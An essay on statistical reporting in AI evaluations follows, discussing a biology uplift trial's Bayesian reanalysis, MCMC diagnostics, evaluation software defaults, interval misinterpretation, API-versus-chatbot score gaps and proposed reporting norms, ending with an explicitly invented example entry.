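Uplift studies show how much the choice of statistical model can matter when successes are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The trial assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without safety classifiers. All were released by August 2025, so the results do not describe current models.

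The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and no human guidance. The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification, and participants could try each as often as they liked. The virus was non-pathogenic, but together the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

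The preregistered main outcome was completing all three of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

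After seeing how little the main comparison could show, they fitted Bayesian models to all five tasks. The one they chose is hierarchical. It gives each participant a skill level and partially pools the effect of language models across tasks. Its estimates differ noticeably from the direct comparison:

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | Confidence |
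| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 | Confidence |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 | Confidence |
| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 | Confidence |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 | Confidence |
| All three core tasks, hierarchical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | Credible |
| A new task of the same kind, hierarchical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | Credible |

For the three core tasks, the estimate moved from below 1 to above 1. The direct comparison depends on nine people. The hierarchical model also uses data from everyone who completed only one or two tasks, and the group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. The two upper limits of 2.62 match by coincidence. The hierarchical model gives a probability of 77.8% that language models help with the core tasks and 85.5% that they help with a new task of the same kind.

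A further Bayesian analysis measured how far people got. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. For each of the four tasks in this analysis, the probability that language models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%.

The estimate for a new task relies on an assumption that the data barely test. Hong and colleagues compared four statistical models by how well they predicted left-out results. Adding participant skill to the model improved the score by about 54 points, but pooling across tasks improved it by less than two. Five tasks, like the two domains in the first HiBayES use case, provide little information about how much the effect varies between them, so the prior on that variation could matter. The researchers used weakly informative priors. Their published sensitivity analysis compares the four models, which gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but doesn't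 vary the priors.

### What the trial reports about its chains

Hong and colleagues ran four chains of 2,000 iterations with NUTS and discarded the first half of each, which left 4,000 draws. They report checking convergence with R-hat and trace plots. The methods section gives no R-hat values and doesn't mention the chain ESS or divergent transitions, but most authors covered by van de Schoot, Winter and colleagues' psychology survey reported even less.

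The missing ESS probably makes little difference to the conclusions. The number most relevant to policy is the upper limit of 2.62, which Hong and colleagues use to argue that large effects are unlikely. If the posterior is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, that limit would have a Monte Carlo error of about 0.11 with a tail ESS of 400, and less than 0.04 with a tail ESS of 4,000. Either way, the limit would stay well below 3.

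The type of interval may matter more. The paper reports credible intervals without specifying whether they are equal-tailed or HDIs. If they are equal-tailed, the HDI for a new task would run from about 0.65 to 2.43 under the same approximation, with an upper limit 0.19 lower than that of the equal-tailed interval.

The researchers also published their analysis code, with instructions for reproducing the results. Readers could rerun the analysis to calculate every diagnostic missing from the paper, but those who have only the paper must trust that the R-hat values were acceptable.

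### Software defaults

The statistics evaluators report often depend on what their software prints. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations, gives an accuracy and a standard error for most of its built-in scorers. It averages repeated attempts at each item before calculating the standard error, so the standard error applies to generalized accuracy if the items are independent. An evaluator who copied this standard error into a safety report after a model failed every item would repeat the "0% ± 0%" mistake.

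The HiBayES software takes Inspect's logs and fits the hierarchical models that Luettgau and colleagues describe in their paper. HiBayES's *Checkers* lists its built-in checks, with these default limits:

| Check | Passes if |
|---|---|
| R-hat | Every value is below 1.01 |
| Bulk-ESS | Every value is above 1,000 |
| Tail-ESS | Every value is above 1,000 |
| Divergent transitions | There are none |

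Users can also compare simulated data with the real results and plot what the priors imply before fitting. The default convergence criteria are better than those in the original paper, which left out tail-ESS and tied the ESS target to the number of draws per chain.

A pass or a fail still needs interpretation. In the user-feedback study by Morandi and Viswanathan, the badly wrong Basic model would easily pass the bulk-ESS check, while the only model whose interval contained the true share would fail it. Four of the five analyses tabulated earlier from the audit of AI judges would also fail. Users can choose which checks to run and change the limits, so a statement that a model "passed all checks" means little without the settings.

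Vitals, an R package from the tidyverse project, turns evaluation results into a table that users analyse themselves. Its analysis guide works through an example in which three language models each attempted 25 questions three times, and a grader marked the answers as incorrect, partly correct or correct. The guide first fits a hierarchical model by maximum likelihood, then a Bayesian version with ten chains of 10,000 iterations. It shows 90% equal-tailed intervals but no R-hat or ESS, though it warns that checking convergence is not trivial.

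The two fits can be checked against each other. By maximum likelihood, a Claude model's odds of a better grade were 1.73 times those of GPT-4.1, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.92 to 3.26. The Bayesian table reports the inverse ratio, with GPT-4.1's odds at 0.62 times Claude's and an interval of 0.30 to 1.09. Inverting the first interval gives 0.31 to 1.09, which nearly matches the Bayesian interval, so the chains almost certainly converged.

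The guide labels its Bayesian results incorrectly. The table has "NA" where the name of a language model should be, and the text describes GPT-4.1 as the baseline, although the numbers fit only if Claude was the baseline. An analyst who trusted the text could conclude that Claude did worse than GPT-4.1. R-hat would not reveal the mistake, because it would be close to 1 whether or not the labels were correct.

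General-purpose Bayesian software prints more. BE/Bi 103 b's course notes, *MCMC diagnostics*, show the ArviZ summary table, which lists the mean, standard deviation, HDI, Monte Carlo errors, bulk-ESS, tail-ESS and R-hat for each parameter. Pasting this table into an appendix would meet all three parts of the reporting proposal, at least for the chain version of ESS. However, the rounding can mislead: the example's R-hat values of 1.007 pass the limit of 1.01, but the table displays them as 1.01, which a reader could take for a borderline failure.

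The HDI in that table contains 94% of the posterior. The vitals guide uses 90% intervals, the HiBayES paper 95% and optstop 97%. For a normal posterior, a 97% interval is about a third wider than a 90% one, and readers who compare intervals from different tools could mistake the extra width for a difference in the evidence.

### Six published analyses compared

The table below compares six documents from this literature that use different statistical methods. They are research papers and a software guide, not developers' system cards. They illustrate what an analyst may disclose under each method, but they cannot show how common each practice is because they are not a random sample.

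| Document | Data | Interval | Method | MCMC diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Pass@k* | Four sets of mathematics problems, 80 attempts per problem | 95% credible | Exact formula | Not applicable |
| D'Oro and colleagues | Tasks in 15 phone apps, with several configurations per task | 95%, bootstrap | Hierarchical bootstrap | Not applicable |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people, five tasks, unlimited attempts | 95% confidence and 95% credible | Exact tests and MCMC | R-hat and trace plots mentioned, no values |
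| Morandi and Viswanathan | Simulated user feedback, repeated 50 times | 95% credible | MCMC | R-hat, bulk-ESS and divergences |
| Pilditch | Nine evaluations, about 200 items each, ten attempts per item | 97% HDI | MCMC | R-hat, chain ESS and divergences, including for failed fits |
| Tidyverse | 25 questions, three language models, three attempts each | 90% confidence and 90% equal-tailed | Maximum likelihood and MCMC | None shown |

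A survey of evaluation reports should count a missing R-hat as a deficiency only in reports that used MCMC. The first two documents have no chains, so they have no R-hat to report. Surveyors can apply this rule only if each report names its method.

Evaluators who used MCMC may have checked convergence even if their reports give no diagnostic numbers. Stan, the software that many R packages use for MCMC, issues warnings automatically. For example, one fit to the eight-schools data in Stan's *Visual MCMC diagnostics* produces warnings about 124 divergent transitions and about low bulk-ESS and tail-ESS. Hong and colleagues fitted their models with brms, which runs on Stan, so they would normally have seen such warnings if the chains had failed in these ways. HiBayES saves its diagnostic results in a separate file, which an evaluator may keep without publishing.

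Authors may report no diagnostics because they saw no warning and felt they had nothing to report, or because they saw a warning and ignored it. A reader may not be able to tell which. Hong and colleagues' statement about R-hat shows that they checked it, but not what they found or what limit they applied.

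## Arguments for and against making these statistics a reporting norm

The case for a reporting norm has four premises:

1. A decision near a threshold depends on how uncertain the result is.
2. An interval computed by MCMC is only as good as the computation.
3. Readers of a report cannot see the computation.
4. Reporting the checks takes only a few lines.

Even if all four premises are true, they support a narrower norm than requiring every evaluation report to give an interval with R-hat and the effective sample size.

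Uncertainty matters more when a score is near the decision threshold than when it is far from it. If a model solves 950 of 1,000 items and the threshold is 25%, no reasonable interval would change the decision. The possibility of a score near the threshold is a reason to report some interval, but it is not a reason to choose an HDI over an equal-tailed or Wilson interval.

An MCMC interval can be unusable if the computation fails, but the computation often doesn't need to be very precise. Once the chains have converged and met the usual effective sample size (ESS) target, the remaining error in an interval limit matters only if the limit is very close to the threshold it is compared with. Readers therefore mainly need to know that the computation had no serious problems.

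Readers who know that a model succeeded on nine of 30 items can recompute a Wilson interval in a minute, but they cannot recompute a hierarchical model's interval from the report alone. An interval from chains that did not converge looks like any other. Unless the evaluator also publishes the data and code, the diagnostics are the only evidence readers have of whether the chains converged.

Reporting these statistics is a small burden if the main text gives only the worst values. Kruschke asks for R-hat and the ESS for every parameter. For the hierarchical model with 102 unknowns, R-hat, bulk-ESS and tail-ESS would fill a table with 306 numbers, which belongs in a supplement. The worst value of each statistic fits in one sentence. A failed check is a larger burden because the evaluator has to rerun the chains or rebuild the model, but they should do that whether or not they report the failure.

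The premises about computation apply only to evaluators who use MCMC. For other evaluators, the argument supports reporting an interval and enough information to recompute it.

### Objections to the diagnostics

Critics can point out that R-hat and the chain ESS are meaningless when there are no chains. A universal rule might do harm, because some evaluators would comply by calculating a meaningless R-hat from their evaluation runs. This objection is sufficient reason to reject a universal rule, but it doesn't apply to a rule limited to evaluators who use MCMC.

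Good diagnostic values could also reassure readers about a bad model, such as the Basic model in the user-feedback study by Morandi and Viswanathan. Omitting the diagnostics there would not have helped, since readers would still have seen the same narrow, wrong interval. Evaluators can reduce the risk by labelling the diagnostics as checks on the computation.

### Favourable priors and frequentist alternatives

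A developer who wants a low estimate of a dangerous capability can choose a prior that favours one. After 20 failures, an optimistic prior nearly halved the upper limit of the highest-density interval (HDI). Kruschke's guidelines alone cannot prevent such manipulation, because they rely on researchers to report all relevant data and analyses honestly.

They do make it easier to spot. If the prior uses earlier results, Kruschke wants the report to show what a vague prior or a range of other informed priors would give. A regulator could go further and prescribe a default prior. Kruschke notes that when comparing statistical models, default priors leave analysts less room for arbitrary choices but may not represent what the analyst knows.

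Frequentist evaluators can also get a favourable result, by trying several prompts and reporting the one that suits them or by dropping inconvenient runs. A prior stated in the report is easier to challenge than a choice the report never mentions, so the risk that evaluators will pick a favourable prior is a better argument for disclosing priors than for avoiding them.

The objection that frequentist intervals would work as well is harder to answer, because it is true for a single pass rate and for large sets of independent items. Requiring Bayesian methods in these cases would add work without improving the results.

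Credible intervals and confidence intervals differ in meaning. A developer needs a posterior to give the probability that a model exceeds a threshold, but not to show how precise a score is.

### How readers understand intervals

Even a correct interval is of little use to readers who misunderstand it, and many do. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistics. About 12 studies, with more than 5,700 participants, covered confidence intervals. Misreadings were common in every group, and experience did not consistently reduce them.

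In the best-known survey, from 2014, 562 students and researchers were shown a fictional professor's 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean and judged six statements about it. One statement was that the true mean had a 95% chance of being in that range. All six were false under the strict definition, but only about 2% of participants rejected all of them. Textbooks may contribute to these errors. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers checked 23 introductory statistics books for *Improving the Interpretation of Confidence and Credible Intervals* and found at least one misinterpretation in 21.

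García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that using a questionnaire with only false statements may have produced this result. They added two statements they considered correct, but Lytsy and colleagues report that others dispute those too. Other critics suggested that participants had a correct reading of the original statements in mind. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, reply that nothing in the data supports this.

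Mistaking a confidence interval for a credible interval often does little damage with evaluation scores, because the two are often nearly the same. After 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, for example, the confidence interval and the flat-prior credible interval both run from 0.57 to 0.63. The mistake becomes dangerous when the two disagree, as when a normal approximation gives a confidence interval of [0, 0] after 20 failures and no successes.

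Many researchers also overestimate how often a repeat study's result will fall inside the original 95% interval. The figure is about 83%, not the 95% they expect, because the second result has its own sampling error, which makes the standard deviation of the difference between the two results √2 times the standard error of one. Switching to credible intervals would not correct this misunderstanding. To show where the score on a new set of items would probably fall, an evaluator needs a wider interval, about √2 times as wide if the new set is the same size.

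Readers still seem to misinterpret intervals less often than significance tests. In one set of studies in the review, 39% of students shown a significance test took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% of students shown a confidence interval. In another, researchers were asked to compare two studies with similar results, only one of them significant. Among those shown confidence intervals, 94.7% of those who did not mention significance testing recognised the similarity, compared with 40.0% of those who did. An evaluator who checks only whether an interval crosses a threshold risks making the same mistake.

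Suzuki (2021), in *Which Type of Statistical Uncertainty Helps Evidence-Based Policymaking?*, tested Bayesian wording on 517 people in Ireland. They imagined being policymakers and read that a new bus line could reduce traffic jams by 1% to 15%. Each saw one of four descriptions of the uncertainty:

| Description of the estimate | Share who chose the bus line |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant (p-value of 2%) | 82% |
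| Not statistically significant (p-value of 25%) | 39% |
| Correct with a probability of 95% | 91% |
| Correct with a probability of 68% | 83% |

Greater uncertainty reduced support by 43 points under the significance wording and by only 8 under the Bayesian wording. Suzuki concludes that the Bayesian version helped people see more clearly that uncertainty is continuous. The smaller change could also mean that participants paid little attention to the probability. Those given the significance wording read about the conventional 5% cut-off and then read that the estimate had missed it. The experiment is good evidence against the labels "significant" and "not significant", but it did not compare credible intervals with confidence intervals.

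Professional readers may pay too little attention to an interval's width. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with 400 policymakers, practitioners and researchers, recruited mainly through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Participants estimated an aid programme's effect by spreading probability over a range of values, then revised their estimates after seeing new results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals. They responded less to the width than a Bayesian would have, and their revised estimates implied 95% intervals 31% narrower than those of a Bayesian with the same starting beliefs.

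Study participants came closer to the Bayesian answer when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. An evaluation report should therefore print the size of the test beside the interval. The number of attempts could mislead on its own, so the report should also give the number of items and, ideally, the effective sample size (ESS) of the data.

Readers can also mistake the precision of an average for consistency in the outcomes behind it. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020) found that participants were willing to pay more for a treatment, and overestimated its effect, when they saw confidence intervals instead of wider intervals showing how much individual outcomes varied. A credible interval for an average would probably mislead readers in the same way. For example, a score of 50% with a narrow interval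 might come from an agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half.

Switching to Bayesian statistics does not prevent misreading either. Wong et al. (2022) found that users of Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, often mistook them for the odds that a hypothesis is true. Overall, the experiments support showing intervals with plain explanations and sample sizes, but they give little reason to prefer one type of interval over another.

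### Published data and code

A skilled reader could learn far more from item-level results and working code than from a table of diagnostics. The reader could change the prior, calculate another interval and find mistakes that no diagnostic detects, such as the swapped labels in the vitals guide. Kruschke asks authors to post the complete script and data, list software versions, fix the random seeds and check that everything runs on another computer. For slow computations, he suggests posting the chains too. Anyone could then calculate R-hat, the ESS and any interval from the chains without refitting the model.

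Safety evaluators often have good reasons to keep their items private, since dangerous tasks may help attackers and published questions can end up in training data. Kruschke suggests substituting dummy data when the real data must stay private, but readers could then test only the code, not the result. A table of passes and failures under anonymous item numbers is usually a better compromise, because the simple hierarchical model needs no other data.

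The diagnostics are still necessary when evaluators publish their item-level results and code, since most readers will never rerun an analysis. Readers also cannot count on having the code. In two of the reviews that Kruschke cites, only seven of 34 articles and two of 11 made it available. An evaluator who has to choose between publishing the diagnostics and publishing the item-level results and code should publish the results and code, but the diagnostics take so little effort to report that evaluators rarely have to choose.

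### Errors of validity

The most serious objection is that these statistics measure the smaller part of the error. An interval describes how the result might vary if the evaluator repeated the test with new attempts or similar items, but it does not account for differences between the test and real use. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) warns that a narrow interval, including a Bayesian one, may reflect faulty background assumptions instead of accurate measurement.

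*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measures one such error. Evaluators usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly, while most people use a chatbot on a website. The researchers compared the two routes for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on nine benchmarks. They sent identical prompts by both routes within seconds of each other and repeated everything five times. They used a new chat for each prompt, turned personalisation off, and graded both sets of answers with the same pipeline.

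The API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. The largest gap came from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The test has 100 pairs of posts about a personal conflict, one from each side, and a model fails a pair if it tells both posters that they are in the right. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% through the chatbot, a gap of 28.4 points.

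The published figures are enough to estimate the sampling error of each API score. Two attempts at an item disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so W is half the average rate of disagreement between runs, and B is the rest of the variance. The last two columns show the resulting 95% margins in percentage points:

| System and benchmark | Items | API score | Chatbot score | Gap | Margin, benchmark accuracy | Margin, generalized accuracy |
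|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, sycophancy | 100 pairs | 72.6% | 44.2% | 28.4 | ±1.2 | ±8.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 133 | 94.0% | 75.0% | 19.0 | ±1.1 | ±3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, BBQ (social bias) | 200 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 3.4 | ±0.2 | ±2.3 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, BBQ | 200 | 91.5% | 93.9% | −2.4 | ±0.9 | ±3.4 |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap is more than three times the wider margin. Even the typical 3.4-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 is larger than the sampling error. More items would shrink the margins but leave the gap unchanged.

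An evaluator can't correct for the gap by subtracting 3.4 points from every API score, because the chatbot scored higher than the API in seven of the 63 pairs of scores, each for one system on one benchmark. The standard deviation of the gaps is about 5.3 points, so if an evaluator used an API score of 93% on 200 items to predict the chatbot's score, sampling error would contribute less than a tenth of the variance in the prediction error. Without the sycophancy test, the standard deviation falls to 3.3 points and sampling error's share rises to about a fifth.

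Adjusting the API to resemble the chatbot did not solve the problem. For the five systems with publicly available system prompts (the hidden instructions a chatbot receives), adding those prompts reduced the average size of the gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy in the cases tested.

Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each chatbot used exactly the same model version as the API, so part of the gap may come from different models. This affects the explanation for the gap more than the objection, since anyone who took the API score for the chatbot's would be wrong by the same amount. A more important limitation is that the researchers used a small set of especially informative questions for six of the benchmarks, and the gap on the full benchmarks could be different.

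A second audit suggests that even the direction of the gap depends on the test setup. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* also compared the chatbot and the API for GPT-5.3 Instant, using 401 prompts and three runs. On BBQ, the chatbot scored 2.8 points below the API, a difference of borderline significance, whereas Wang and colleagues found it 2.4 points above. The audits used different BBQ questions, and one was run on paid accounts while the other was run logged out. On another benchmark, SafetyBench, the chatbot scored 2.6 points below the API without web search and 3.8 points above it with web search.

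These results show that a sampling interval can badly understate the total uncertainty, but it is still useful because validity errors add to sampling error instead of replacing it. Wang and colleagues also needed intervals to show that the gap was more than noise, and they calculated two. For the interval of 1.2 to 5.6, they treated the nine benchmarks as a sample from a wider population. For the other, 2.8 to 3.6, they used a bootstrap that resampled only the items within each benchmark. The first is almost six times as wide because the average gap ranged from 0.3 points on one benchmark to 11.9 on another. Readers could easily misinterpret either interval without a description of what it covers.

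The objection does change an evaluator's priorities. Once the chains meet the usual targets, running 100 items through the real product will probably reveal more than doubling the number of draws. The objection also affects how a report should describe its intervals. *Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) rejects the name "uncertainty interval" because such intervals leave out uncertainty about background assumptions, and proposes "compatibility interval" instead. A sentence on how the test differed from real use would help more than a new name, though the name might help too.

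### Three possible norms

A norm could require all three statistics in every report, require only intervals, or make the requirements depend on the method:

| Norm | Analysis without chains | Analysis with MCMC | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI, ESS and R-hat always | Asks for numbers that don't exist | Interval and basic diagnostics | Encourages needless MCMC or meaningless diagnostics |
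| Intervals only | Interval | Interval, with no evidence that the chains worked | Can hide a failed computation |
| Conditional rule | Interval, with its type and target | The same, plus priors and diagnostics | Longer, and depends on evaluators naming their method |

Requiring all three is easy to check but penalises evaluators for choosing simple, reliable methods. The intervals-only norm is close to the international network's current guidance, which also accepts standard errors. That norm works well for most simple scores, but it would let an evaluator publish results like those of Pilditch's ranking analysis, in which nearly all the draws were divergent, without the warning he attached.

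Under the conditional rule, every report states:

- the quantity estimated, such as benchmark or generalized accuracy;
- the number of items and of attempts per item;
- the type of interval and the probability or confidence level.

An analysis that uses MCMC adds:

- the priors;
- the number of chains;
- the worst R-hat;
- the lowest bulk-ESS and tail-ESS;
- the number of divergent transitions, if the sampler reports them.

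The rule should require reports to state the prior even when they use an exact Bayesian formula, because the result still depends on it. It should also require disclosure of any approximation, as Kruschke's guidelines do, because an evaluator could otherwise avoid the diagnostics by switching to variational inference. The "worst" diagnostic values should cover every parameter and every reported quantity, because an evaluator could otherwise leave out the ones that failed.

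The conditional rule requires disclosure but does not set values that the diagnostics must meet. A ban on divergent transitions, for example, would have rejected the best model in the user-feedback study. With disclosure, readers can judge whether a failed diagnostic matters for the conclusion. The rule also lets evaluators choose the type of interval. They might use an HDI for a model that never succeeds and an equal-tailed interval for a decision about a threshold.

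### A specimen entry

The following entry shows how an MCMC analysis could meet the conditional rule. The model, the benchmark and all the numbers are invented.

In an invented example, Model X succeeded in 186 of 600 attempts on a network-intrusion benchmark (120 tasks, five attempts each), which carry about as much information as 230 independent attempts. Its estimated generalized accuracy is 0.31 (posterior median), with a 95% equal-tailed credible interval of 0.25 to 0.37. The probability that this accuracy exceeds the threshold of 0.30 is 0.63, compared with 0.74 under the prior. All tests used the API, and the interval does not cover differences between the API and the chatbot. The analysis used a hierarchical logistic model with priors μ ~ Normal(0, 1.5) and σ ~ HalfNormal(1), and ran four chains of 2,000 draws each after warm-up. Across all parameters and reported quantities, the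 highest R-hat was 1.004, the lowest bulk-ESS was 1,850 and the lowest tail-ESS was 2,100. There were no divergent transitions. Doubling the scale of both priors moved each interval limit by less than 0.01.

The diagnostics take up one sentence and imply a Monte Carlo error of about 0.002 in each interval limit, which is too small to matter when the threshold lies near the middle of the interval. The probabilities are more informative for the decision. Running 600 attempts lowered the chance that the model exceeds the threshold only from 0.74 to 0.63, so a developer who needs a clearer answer should test the model on more tasks.

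A reader can also check the interval without MCMC. With a score of 0.31 and a data ESS of 230, the standard error is √(0.31 × 0.69/230), or 0.030, which gives a conventional 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.37. An evaluator who needed only the interval could have used that formula and left out the second paragraph.
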